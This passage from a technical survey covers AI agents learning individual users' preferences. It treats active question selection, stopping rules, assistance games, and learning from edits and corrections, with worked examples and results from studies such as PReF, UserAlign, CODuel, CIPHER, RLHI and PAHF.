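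It is fairer to compare each method's gain over the pooled model in the same study. VPL gained between 0.1 and 0.3 points in all three studies, so it adds almost nothing on this dataset. SPL gained 1.0 point in its developers' tests and 2.8 in the later ones. The results conflict mainly on PLUS, which gained 11.3 points in the first study and 1.9 in the last. The smaller training set or the limit of four past comparisons may have lowered the later result. PLUS can also be unstable in training, and Nam and colleagues warn that it may be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Wang and colleagues used the original code and tuned each method by its developers' guidelines, but that doesn't guarantee that PLUS trained properly on different data.

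These benchmarks can exaggerate the gain to expect with real users. MRM beat a pooled model by almost 20 points on UF-P-2, but by only 0.9 points on PRISM, where real people made the choices and many pairs probably had a response that most people would prefer. Wang and colleagues tested P-TTT only on constructed users.

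## Which questions should an agent ask, and when should it stop?

The methods described so far learn from whatever comparisons a user has made. An agent that chooses its own questions can learn more from the same number of answers, because it can skip the many comparisons that reveal almost nothing about the user. For example, nearly everyone prefers an accurate reply about descaling a kettle to a wrong one, and when two replies differ by only a few words, everyone's choice is close to random.

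An agent that picks pairs at random uses up much of the user's patience on questions like these. In the earlier two-type example, the agent needed an average of 5.6 questions to find out whether a user wanted short or full replies. If only one in five random pairs differs in length, it needs 28 on average.

### Choosing the most informative question

One simple approach, called uncertainty sampling, is to ask the question whose answer the agent finds hardest to predict. If the agent thinks the user will pick response A with probability p, the entropy of the answer measures this uncertainty in bits:

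H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the agent is certain. But an answer can be hard to predict either because the agent doesn't know what the user wants or because the user has no clear preference. Suppose the agent thinks the short and full types are equally likely and has two questions to choose from.

| Question | Short type picks A | Full type picks A | Agent's prediction |
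|---|---|---|---|
| A three-line reply (A) or a full page (B) | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Two three-line replies with slightly different wording | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both answers have an entropy of 1 bit, so uncertainty sampling rates the questions equally. Only the question about length separates the two types. To see this, the agent can subtract the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew the user's type:

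information gain = H(average of p over the types) − average of H(p) over the types

This difference equals the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about the type, which is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits for the question about length and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the question about wording. Choosing the question with the largest information gain is a standard idea in Bayesian active learning. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes that approach as treating the user's reward as a random variable and choosing the question that most reduces uncertainty about it.

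Information gain treats every fact about a user as equally worth knowing, even if the agent can't use it. For example, an agent that only books train tickets doesn't need to know whether the user likes jokes.

### When another question isn't worth the trouble

To decide whether to ask, the agent needs to measure questions and replies on the same scale. Let N be the number of future replies that the preference affects, and c the cost to the user of answering one question. Let V(b) be the expected value of a reply if the agent makes its best choice given its current beliefs b. Without another question, the agent expects to provide N · V(b). With one, it expects N times the average of V over the beliefs it might hold afterwards, minus c. The question is therefore worth asking if

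N · ( E[ V(b after the answer) ] − V(b) ) > c

and the agent should stop when no available question passes this test.

Suppose a reply is worth 1 if it has the length the user wants and 0 otherwise. When the two types are equally likely, V is 0.5. One answer raises V to 0.75, so the question is worth 0.25N. If a reply of the wrong length bothers the user as much as answering a question does, c is 1, and the agent should ask if it expects to write more than four replies.

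This rule can stop too early because it considers only the next question. After one answer that points to "short", the agent assigns that type a probability of 0.75. The next answer will either raise this to 0.9 or return it to 0.5. Neither result gives the agent a reason to switch to full replies, so by this rule the next question is worthless. But two more answers could change which replies the agent chooses, so it should compare stopping now with the best plan for several questions. Here the best plan is to continue until one type leads by a certain number of answers. The table shows how many future replies justify each lead when c is 1.

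| Lead at which the agent stops | Chance of picking the right type | Average number of questions | Future replies needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 90% | 3.2 | 15 |
| 3 | 96.4% | 5.6 | 37 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 7.8 | 95 |

An agent that expects to write 20 such replies should stop asking once one answer leads by two, which takes about three questions. If it knows from other users that nine in ten people want short replies, it already has the equivalent of that lead and shouldn't ask at all.

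In practice, the agent has to estimate c, which varies between people and questions. Judging two long reports takes more effort than judging two greetings. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), the agent plans its proposals taking into account how hard each will be to evaluate. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) write their objective as a weighted sum of the user's effort and the model's errors, but they gave everyone five minutes in their experiments. Researchers often fix the time or the number of questions in advance, which avoids having to estimate c.

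### PReF: learning a whole user vector

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, a method that combines question selection with the linear reward form described earlier. In that form, users differ only in the weights they give to shared features, termed base reward functions in PReF.

PReF learns the base functions from a table like LoRe's, with one row per person, except that each column is a pair of responses. A cell contains 1 if the rater preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second. If P is the table of underlying probabilities, the linear form implies that

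P = σ( Λᵀ Φ )

where Λ holds one user vector per rater and Φ holds, for each pair, the difference between the two responses' base scores. One of the study's datasets has 84 simulated users, 100 pairs and 8 base functions. P then has 8,400 cells, but Λ and Φ together contain only 8 × (84 + 100) = 1,472 numbers.

Fitting both factors at once is unstable, and different runs can give very different results. PReF therefore starts with a singular value decomposition of the observed table, a standard way to approximate a table by a product of two smaller ones. Next, it trains a neural network to reproduce the resulting base scores from the text of the responses. It then adjusts the network and the user vectors together using the Bradley–Terry loss, with a penalty on large user vectors. Without the penalty, the scales of the base scores and user vectors could drift, because doubling every base score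 and halving every user vector leaves the predictions unchanged.

The method needs many people to judge the same pairs, which PRISM doesn't provide. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o play PRISM participants, with 50 simulated participants judging each pair. These judgments still covered only about 3% of the table.

For a new user, PReF fits only the user vector λ, as the earlier linear methods do, but it also keeps track of how uncertain the fit is. Let z be the difference in base scores between the two responses in a question, and λ̂ the current estimate. PReF computes the matrix

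H = βI + Σ σ′(λ̂ · z) · z zᵀ

where the sum runs over the questions asked so far, I is the identity matrix, β is the strength of the penalty, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The slope is steepest when the user could easily pick either response, so those questions add most to H. The confidence region contains every vector λ for which (λ − λ̂)ᵀ H (λ − λ̂) ≤ ζ². With two base functions, this is an ellipse that is narrow in the directions the questions have tested and wide in the others.

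For any candidate question, the largest error that λ̂ could be making in the predicted reward gap is

max |(λ − λ̂) · z| = ζ · √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z )

PReF asks the question for which this is largest. ζ is the same for every question, so the agent can choose without knowing it. This helps because the value of ζ that guarantees the region contains the true vector grows exponentially with the number of base functions.

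With the earlier features of brevity and warmth and β = 1, suppose the agent asks about two replies that differ by 2 points in brevity but not in warmth. After the answer, √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z) is 1.50 for another question of the same kind and 2.00 for one whose replies differ by 2 points in warmth instead. The agent therefore asks about warmth next. PReF can also create such a question by finding the least-tested direction and steering a language model to write two responses at opposite ends of it.

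With simulated users, PReF predicted preferences as well from 15 questions chosen this way as from more than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues say 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a user's weights. On the 84-user dataset, with a language model as judge, the personalised responses beat the original model's 77% of the time after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. PReF has no stopping rule, and an agent with one might have skipped the last ten questions, since they added only two percentage points.

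**The human test** had 28 volunteers, although the chart of individual results shows 25. They were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. For each of 30 prompts, they saw two responses and picked one or neither, which counted as a tie. PReF chose the first 15 questions and used the answers to estimate each person's weights. For the other 15, the prompts were random and participants compared an ordinary GPT-4o response with a personalised one. They didn't know that the two halves had different purposes.

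The researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, so they had it revise its response in many styles, such as formal and humorous, and used each person's weights to select one revision. Participants preferred the personalised response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, which fits the large differences between participants. Some almost always preferred the personalised response, and others were close to indifferent.

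This is encouraging because the base functions came entirely from simulated users and still helped with real ones. But, as in the FSPO study, some of the improvement may have come from changes most people like rather than from knowing the individual. The test also didn't include a group that answered random questions, so the evidence that PReF's selected questions work better than random ones comes from the simulations.

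### UserAlign: finding one good reply

PReF tries to learn every weight, including those that make no difference to the reply the user needs now. Pădurean and colleagues' own method, UserAlign, asks only about possible replies to the current request. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes 20 candidate replies.
2. UserAlign estimates a user vector from the answers so far and picks the reply with the highest estimated reward.
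3. It searches the other replies, and all the user vectors that are still plausible, for the reply that could beat the current pick by the largest margin.
4. If that margin is below a threshold ε, the agent stops and gives the user its current pick. Otherwise it asks the user to compare the two replies and returns to step 2.

The stopping test is like the earlier rule, but it uses the largest possible improvement instead of the expected one. A developer can choose a higher ε to make the agent ask fewer questions.

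Deciding which vectors are still plausible is difficult. The version with a mathematical guarantee keeps every vector whose total loss is within a certain distance of the lowest. With the 64 features used for text, that distance is over 640, while a single answer can add at most about 3 to a vector's loss, so the agent would need more than 200 answers to rule out any vector. UserAlign therefore treats each answer as error-free and discards every vector that predicts the opposite choice.

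This partly restores the oracle assumption, and a single mistaken answer can rule out the user's true vector. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people have clear and stable preferences during a short session about one task. A mistake also does less harm when the agent only needs to find one good reply, since several may be almost equally good.

The UserAlign study tested the method on 960 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some role-played a persona and others followed their own tastes. Each person compared candidate replies to one request, then compared the method's final choice with the language model's default reply. For food questions answered from people's own tastes, UserAlign's choice beat the default 85.8% of the time after ten comparisons, against 76.7% when the comparisons were random. With 120 people in each group, this gap is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could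 be chance. For images, the gap after 20 comparisons was smaller (82.4% against 79.2%).

A reply picked at random from the food candidates won only 43.8% of the time, so even random questions helped a great deal. Choosing the questions well added a smaller improvement. The study fixed the number of comparisons, so it didn't test the stopping rule on people.

Ten comparisons are a lot to ask for one dinner suggestion. UserAlign starts over with every request, so the answers don't help with the next one. N in the stopping rule is therefore 1, and the questions are worthwhile only if this one reply matters a great deal.

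### Learning while serving

An agent can also learn without a separate round of questions by showing two replies to each real request and recording which one the user picks. But then a poor reply shown to learn something is itself a cost, because the user came for help. Strong regret measures this cost:

regret = 2 · U(best reply) − U(first reply shown) − U(second reply shown)

Here U is how much this user values a reply. If three replies are worth 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, showing the worst two gives a regret of 0.9, and showing the best two gives 0.2. Even an agent that knows the user perfectly can't avoid that 0.2, because it has to show two different replies. The excess regret is the regret minus this unavoidable part.

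*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) learns this way from scratch for each user. It writes two replies word by word without changing the language model's weights. For one reply, it favours words that are likely under the language model and that a small reward network predicts the user will like. For the other, it adds a bonus for words whose reward is uncertain. The user's choice between the two then updates the reward network. In tests, GPT-4o played users who wanted a particular quality in replies, such as conciseness. Scores rose sharply over the first 20 rounds and peaked after 40 to 60.

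Qu and colleagues also tested T-POP with unreliable answers. Reversing 30% of the simulated user's choices lowered its score only from 0.656 to 0.649, compared with 0.451 for an untrained reward network. Reversing half the choices, which makes them useless as evidence of what the user wants, still gave a score of 0.610. More than three-quarters of the improvement over the untrained network therefore seems to have come from something other than the user's preferences, so the small drop at 30% may not show that T-POP tolerates noise.

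In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) introduce CODuel, which uses what it learned from earlier users to serve the next one. They tested it on TutorDuel, a benchmark in which 350 simulated students arrive one after another and each asks 24 questions. For every question, the tutor shows answers in two of six teaching styles, such as a rigorous proof or a worked example, and the student picks one.

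CODuel represents a student with seven numbers. Six measure how much the student likes each style, and the seventh measures how closely the student's choices follow a language model's rating of which style suits the question. When a student finishes, CODuel updates its description of how these numbers vary across students. It uses this description as its prior for the next student, then updates its estimate of that student's numbers by Bayes' rule after each choice. CODuel also checks whether the prior would have helped to predict earlier students' choices. If not, it learns about the new student from scratch.

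To choose which two styles to show, CODuel minimises

expected regret now + (questions left) × (expected regret per question after seeing the choice)

so it will accept a worse pair now if the student's choice is likely to improve later answers. The table shows the percentage of random pairs' excess regret that each method removed. None of the students or topics had played a part in designing CODuel.

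| Method | Eight new student profiles | 350 students with mixed traits | 350 students with added quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning each student from scratch | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| HierTS, which learns the average student | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| CODuel | **48** | **44** | **46** |
| Best fixed weights per student, chosen in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

The learned prior accounts for most of CODuel's advantage. Removing it increased excess regret by 29% to 31%. In development tests, looking ahead lowered excess regret by only 0.5% compared with always showing the pair that seemed best at the time, a difference that could easily be chance. A population's spread matters as well as its average. HierTS, which assumes that students cluster around a learned average, did worse on the eight new profiles than learning each student from scratch.

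T-POP and UserAlign also start from scratch, so they can't benefit from earlier users in this way, but Puech and colleagues didn't test either on TutorDuel. *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026) takes a middle course by creating a set of candidate personas from the user's own history. Its method, ID-TAP, then compares the persona that seems best with a challenger chosen partly for what the comparison would reveal.

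The students in TutorDuel are all simulated. A language model read a description of each student and made that student's choices. Two of the researchers also judged 204 pairs on the students' behalf. The model agreed with one researcher 74.0% of the time and with the other 73.0%, while the researchers agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. The model is therefore about as good as a person at guessing what a described student would like, but this is little evidence of what real students choose. Students also may not learn the most from the style they like.

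### Comparisons or questions in words?

An answer in words can give much more information than a choice between two replies. It can also describe a preference that the reward model has no feature for. For example, the user described earlier who wanted sources cited could say so in a sentence.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li and colleagues tested this idea, which they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). They prompted GPT-4 to interview people in one of three ways: with open questions, with yes-or-no questions, or by making up examples for the person to judge. GPT-4 then used the transcript to predict the person's other judgements. The 388 participants answered questions about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

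The study compared GATE with asking people to describe in writing what they wanted and, for articles, with having people label existing examples. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written descriptions in all three subjects, though the study was too small to rule out chance for the bread question. For articles, open questions did significantly better than labelling. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so.

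People can also describe their preferences wrongly. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". Concrete examples can expose such mistakes, which is a reason to combine verbal questions with comparisons. GPT-4 also had no explicit measure of its uncertainty. It was only prompted to ask informative questions that were easy to answer, and Li and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates like those used in active learning.

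*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) combines the two approaches in another way, in robotics. People who teach a robot attend to some aspects of a task and neglect others, so the robot works out which aspects the teaching covered poorly, asks for comparisons that focus on them, and explains what the person should look at. In simulation, using information about the neglected aspects improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each helped the robot recover what people wanted, and they worked better together.

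### Assistance games

In all these methods, the agent asks and the person answers. In an assistance game, by contrast, the person and the agent act in the same environment and share a goal that only the person knows, so asking a question is just one of the agent's possible actions.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) defines such a game by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state, a_H the human's action, a_R the agent's action, and θ a description of the goal. Both players know how likely each θ was at the start, but only the human sees the actual one. Because they receive the same reward, the human has a reason to teach and the agent to learn, without any extra reward for either.

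Suppose a coding agent is 70% sure which of two folder layouts a user wants, and a wrong guess would take the user ten minutes to fix. Acting now would lose the user an average of three minutes, while asking would take one minute, so asking is better. But if the user is about to create a file whose location will show which layout they want, watching might add only half a minute of delay. If the agent were 98% sure, it should act at once, because that would lose an average of only 12 seconds. The earlier stopping rule is a special case of this calculation in which the agent can only ask or act.

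Solving such a game is hard because each player's best behaviour depends on the other's. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues showed that the problem is simpler if the human's behaviour follows a fixed rule. Finding the agent's best response is then equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a single agent has to act without seeing part of the state, in this case the goal. Exact solutions are still practical only for small problems, and earlier studies of assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer.

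Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) approximately solved a much larger game in *AssistanceZero*. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The pair gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses a point for each incorrect one.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict the house plan and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to simulate sequences of moves and choose the best one. With a simulated partner, this assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the partner's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated a human expert reduced them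 only to 241.

In a test with real people, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human, in random order. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When it made the walls too tall and the participant removed one block, it removed the rest.

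The assistant could only move, place blocks and break them, so it learned the plan entirely by watching. The experiment shows that an agent can balance acting against waiting for more evidence, but it doesn't test whether the agent would ask good questions.

Assistance games still need assumptions about people, which are built into the model of human behaviour used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues found that models of a player who builds as efficiently as possible predicted real players' actions poorly. Their best approach combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions from five people. A person's behaviour is much harder to model when they are writing, managing a calendar or giving advice, and an agent with the wrong model will misinterpret what the person does. The framework also assumes that the person knows the goal from the start, though people often work out what they want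 as they go.

More recent theory has made progress on the planning problem, but under restrictive conditions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers people who choose actions partly to show the robot what they want. It gives an exact solution to the game for cases where the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first learning algorithms with efficiency guarantees for games that the same human and assistant play repeatedly.

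Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how a developer could train a chatbot this way. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the chatbot had completed the task. A clarifying question would earn reward if it led to a better result. Standard RLHF usually compares single replies and gives the model little incentive to ask. They haven't tested the proposal, and its success would depend on how closely the simulated user resembled real people, including how soon they tire of questions.

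## What can an agent learn from feedback it did not ask for?

The house-building assistant asked no questions but learned from the blocks its partner removed. Users of ordinary assistants often give similar evidence when they edit drafts, correct mistakes, send follow-up messages or interrupt tasks, and they sometimes press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Much of this is implicit feedback, which is evidence about preferences from what users do anyway.

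Implicit feedback accumulates as people use an agent, so the developer's budget doesn't limit it the way it limits paid comparisons. Someone who edits one draft every working day makes about 250 edits a year, but might answer only ten of the agent's questions.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, measured how often users give unsolicited feedback by having GPT-4o classify their messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% moved on to a new request. Another 26.5% tried the same request again with some feedback, such as asking for more detail, and 4.8% repeated it with nothing added. Only 1.25% expressed satisfaction, about one for every 21 retries with feedback. Satisfied users usually leave without comment, as do users who have given up, so an agent can't tell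 from silence alone whether it helped.

Every kind of unrequested feedback has more than one plausible explanation.

| What the user does | One explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a draft | The style was wrong for this user | A fact was wrong, or the recipient is unusual |
| Leaves a draft alone | The draft was good | It wasn't worth fixing |
| Corrects the agent | The agent has a lasting preference wrong | The user wants something different this once |
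| Asks for more detail | The reply was too short | The reply made the user curious |
| Interrupts a task | The agent was doing the wrong thing | The user ran out of time |
| Presses thumbs-up | The reply helped | The reply was pleasant to read |

### One shortened draft

Suppose an agent writes a 200-word email and the user cuts it to 80 words before sending it. The user may like short emails in general, or today's recipient may be a manager who reads only the first few lines. Or the draft may have described a meeting that has since moved, and the user deleted that paragraph.

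Suppose the agent considers these three explanations equally likely after the edit. A user with a general taste for brevity shortens 80% of long drafts. Under either of the other explanations, the user shortens only 10% of long drafts to people other than the manager. If the next long draft goes to someone else and the user shortens it too, the probability of a general taste rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 80%. If the user leaves it alone, the probability falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 10%. Another long draft to the same manager would help distinguish the other two explanations.

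The text of the edit is also evidence. Cutting a few words from every sentence suggests a style preference, while deleting one paragraph with a date in it suggests an error. An agent that records only the amount of editing can't distinguish the two. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions or replacements of words or word fragments needed to turn one text into the other. Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" counts as about one, however important the date, while deleting a polite closing line might count as twelve.

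### Learning a written preference from edits

An early method for learning from edits stores an explanation of each one along with the situation in which the user made it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, call the method CIPHER. For each new document, it works as follows:

1. The agent finds the past documents most similar to the new one and retrieves the preference it stored for each, such as "bullet points, brief".
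2. A language model merges these into one description.
3. The agent writes its response using this description.
4. The user edits the response.
5. If the edit is very small, the agent stores the description it has just used. Otherwise, a language model suggests a preference that would explain the edit, and the agent stores that instead.

CIPHER never changes the language model's weights. It could handle the manager in the example because emails to the same person tend to look alike, so the agent would retrieve the preference for brevity only for emails to the manager.

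Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 as both the agent and the user. The user's preferences depended on where the source document came from. For example, the user wanted summaries of Wikipedia pages to use bullet points and summaries of film reviews to use questions and answers. The agent had to work out the kind of document. The best versions of CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. An agent given the true preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%.

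Two simpler agents each learned a single preference for all documents. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, they did somewhat better on emails, but their summaries needed 20% and 35% more editing. Applying a preference from one situation to every situation can therefore be worse than ignoring the edits.

In a small human evaluation, seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER's to those of the best competing method in 11. They judged general quality, and the preferences CIPHER had learned weren't theirs. CIPHER tries to infer a preference from every substantial edit, so it might store a preference for brevity after a user deletes a false statement. The experiments don't test how often this would happen, because the simulated user edited only to satisfy its stylistic preferences.

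A successor paper, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026), studies how to train the language model itself on edits. A single edit provides three kinds of training data. The edited text is an example to imitate. The edited text and the original form a comparison, with the edited text preferred. The edit distance is a penalty that reinforcement learning can try to reduce.

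Imitating users' edits works best when users fully correct the drafts. Let γ be the smallest probability that a user turns a draft straight into the ideal text. Misra and colleagues prove that the edited texts are then at most 1 − γ times as far from the ideal distribution of texts as the drafts were. One round of editing therefore removes at least 60% of the distance if γ is 0.6, but may remove only 5% if γ is 0.05, in which case a model that imitates the edits copies most of the original faults. Learning from comparisons between drafts and edits requires only that people tend to edit towards better text. Under the paper's precise version of that assumption, these comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model.

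To test this, Misra and colleagues simulated a strong user, who enforces every preference in each edit, and a weak user, who enforces only a random few. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails from one kind of user, then tested it on 200 new tasks with the strong user. The table shows the edit distance as a fraction of the response's length, so lower is better.

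| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | **0.34** | **0.34** |
| Both objectives at once | **0.21** | **0.36** | **0.34** | 0.49 |
| Choosing between trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

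Imitation barely helped on summaries when the training edits came from the weak user, as the theory predicts. Training on comparisons worked better with the weak user, but on the strong user's summaries it made the model worse than no training at all. The researchers did not test the cost-based method because it was hard to implement.

The last row is the most relevant to an individual. The agent starts with several trained models, so it only has to learn which one suits this user. It mostly uses the model whose responses have needed the least editing, but gives a bonus to models it has seldom tried. No individual is likely to supply 20,000 edits, but a company whose employees write in a shared style might. The results again all come from simulated users.

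### Learning from real conversations

Jin and colleagues used real people's messages. Their approach, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), begins with a written summary of each user's past conversations, called a persona, which is much like the summaries in PLUS. RLHI then creates comparisons in one of two ways.

The researchers use **user-guided rewrites** when a user has complained or asked for a change. The model revises its earlier response using the user's follow-up message, and the revision counts as better than the original. The researchers then score both responses with a reward model that takes the persona as input, and discard the pair if the revision scores lower. They also filter out low-quality prompts and responses.

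User-based rewards also work for requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 responses, the reward model scores each one based on the user's persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a comparison.

Both methods then train the model with DPO and include the persona in the prompt. The model learns what different kinds of user want, so adapting it to a new user requires only a persona.

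The researchers evaluated the models on 100 held-out WildChat users with at least ten conversations each. OpenAI's o3 read each user's earlier conversations and judged whether the user would prefer a model's response or ChatGPT's original one. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B won 32.5% of these comparisons. Training on user-guided rewrites raised this to 54.9%, and training with user-based rewards raised it to 52.5%, both with the user's persona in the prompt. Training on the same prompts with a reward model that ignored personas raised it to 48.4%, so about 70% of the largest improvement did not require learning about individuals.

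Ten people also judged 50 responses each and preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They were judging on behalf of the WildChat users, and the study didn't compare RLHI with the training that ignored personas, so it can't show that learning about individuals helped.

The training data had another weakness. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but had Llama rewrite all of ChatGPT's replies. A complaint about ChatGPT's reply thus became feedback on one the user never saw.

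User-guided rewrites improved the score by about 23 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 without it. Some users had given contradictory or harmful feedback. But the researchers also count feedback that conflicts with common expectations as noise, so such a filter may remove some of the unusual tastes that personalisation is supposed to serve. Training on data from 1,268 users also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten, in line with the earlier error bound that favoured more raters over more answers from each.

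### Asking, acting and learning from corrections

An agent that can both ask questions and accept corrections has two chances to learn from each task. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, combine the two in a system called PAHF. It keeps a separate set of short written notes for each user and handles a request in three steps:

1. **Ask.** The agent searches the notes for anything relevant. If the request is still ambiguous, it asks one question and saves the answer.
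2. **Act.** It chooses an action based on the request, the notes and any answer.
3. **Correct.** If the result is wrong, the user corrects it. A language model decides whether the correction says anything about the user's preferences. If so, the agent merges it into the most similar existing note, or adds a new note if none is similar enough.

Liang and colleagues built two benchmarks for this. In the household benchmark, a simulated robot fetches or puts away objects for 40 simulated users whose preferences depend on the situation. One of them, Alex, usually drinks black coffee but wants herbal tea when drowsy. In the shopping benchmark, the agent shops for 20 users, choosing one of three products or none. The wrong products often have several features the user likes and one that rules them out.

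The agent starts with no notes and learns from feedback on a set of tasks. It then faces new tasks for the same users without feedback, which tests what it has learned. Next, the users' preferences change, so the original learning tasks return with different correct answers, and the agent can again receive feedback. A final test without feedback measures how well it has adapted. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that the agent, GPT-4o, completed correctly.

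| Agent | Household, first preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, first preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | **70.5** | **68.8** | **41.3** | **70.3** |

Removing corrections lowers scores far more than removing questions. Without corrections, the household score after the change falls by 33 points, to below that of an agent with no memory. Once its notes give an answer, the questions-only agent no longer detects any ambiguity, so it stops asking and keeps acting on preferences the user has abandoned. Removing questions lowers the score by at most 3.4 points in any test. Questions help most early on, when the agent has just met a user and would otherwise have to learn by making mistakes.

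(The agent with no memory probably improved on the household tasks because the first preferences were deliberately unconventional and the change reversed them. Wanting an energy drink when drowsy is easier to guess than wanting herbal tea.)

Liang and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of mistakes. Over T tasks, suppose the user's preferences change K times and a fraction γ of tasks are ambiguous. (This γ is unrelated to the one for edits.) If the agent asks k questions about each ambiguous task, and each answer cuts the probability of choosing wrongly by a factor of m, the expected number of mistakes is at most about

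K + γ · T · m^(−k)

For 1,000 tasks, five changes, 200 ambiguous tasks and one question with m = 4, the formula gives 5 + 200/4 = 55 mistakes. A second question would reduce this to 17.5, but the formula includes no penalty for asking.

The proof assumes that users always answer truthfully and that a single correction reveals everything the agent needs until the next change. These assumptions treat the user as an oracle, as RLHF has treated raters. All the users in the experiments were simulated, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF has no way to handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback.

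### When preferences change

An example from Liang and colleagues shows why corrections are hard to interpret. Kate says that her favourite drink is Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and when the robot brings Coke, she says that she prefers tea when sleepy. This is an exception, so the robot should keep its note about Coke. On the third day the robot brings tea, and Kate says that she now prefers coffee when sleepy. This is a change, so the robot should replace tea with coffee in its notes. Kate's words make the difference clear, but if she had only sent the drink back and asked for another, the robot could not have told which had happened.

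An agent without such an explanation can check whether the new behaviour persists and where it appears. If the user from the earlier example shortens drafts to several people over several weeks, a lasting change is more likely. If only emails to the manager get shorter, the agent should apply the preference only to those. It can also ask whether the user wants the change from now on, but it shouldn't treat the reply as final, since the PRISM-X study found that people's stated preferences agreed only weakly with their behaviour.

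Until the agent knows, it has to decide how much weight to give old evidence. Suppose every reply produces one piece of feedback, and 80% of the time that feedback points to the length the user currently prefers. The agent follows the majority of its last n pieces of feedback. The table shows how often it gets the length wrong while the user's preference stays the same, and the expected number of wrong replies after the preference reverses.

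| Feedback remembered (n) | Wrong replies with no change | Wrong in the 20 replies after a change | Wrong in the 100 replies after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.6 | 20.6 |
| 3 | 10.4% | **3.7** | 12.0 |
| 9 | 2.0% | 5.2 | **6.8** |
| 21 | 0.1% | 11.0 | 11.1 |

An agent that forgets too fast keeps reacting to noise. With n = 1, it adapts to a change almost immediately but keeps getting one reply in five wrong. If it forgets too slowly, it makes about (n + 1)/2 mistakes after each change before the new feedback outweighs the old. Of these four settings, n = 3 is best if preferences reverse every 20 replies, and n = 9 is best if they reverse every 100.

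The agent can forget different things at different speeds, since a user's job rarely changes but their current project may change every month. Saving the date and situation with each note also makes mistakes easier to undo. If a user's preference seemed to change only because they were in a hurry one week, the agent can restore the old preference without relearning it.

### Memory in deployed assistants

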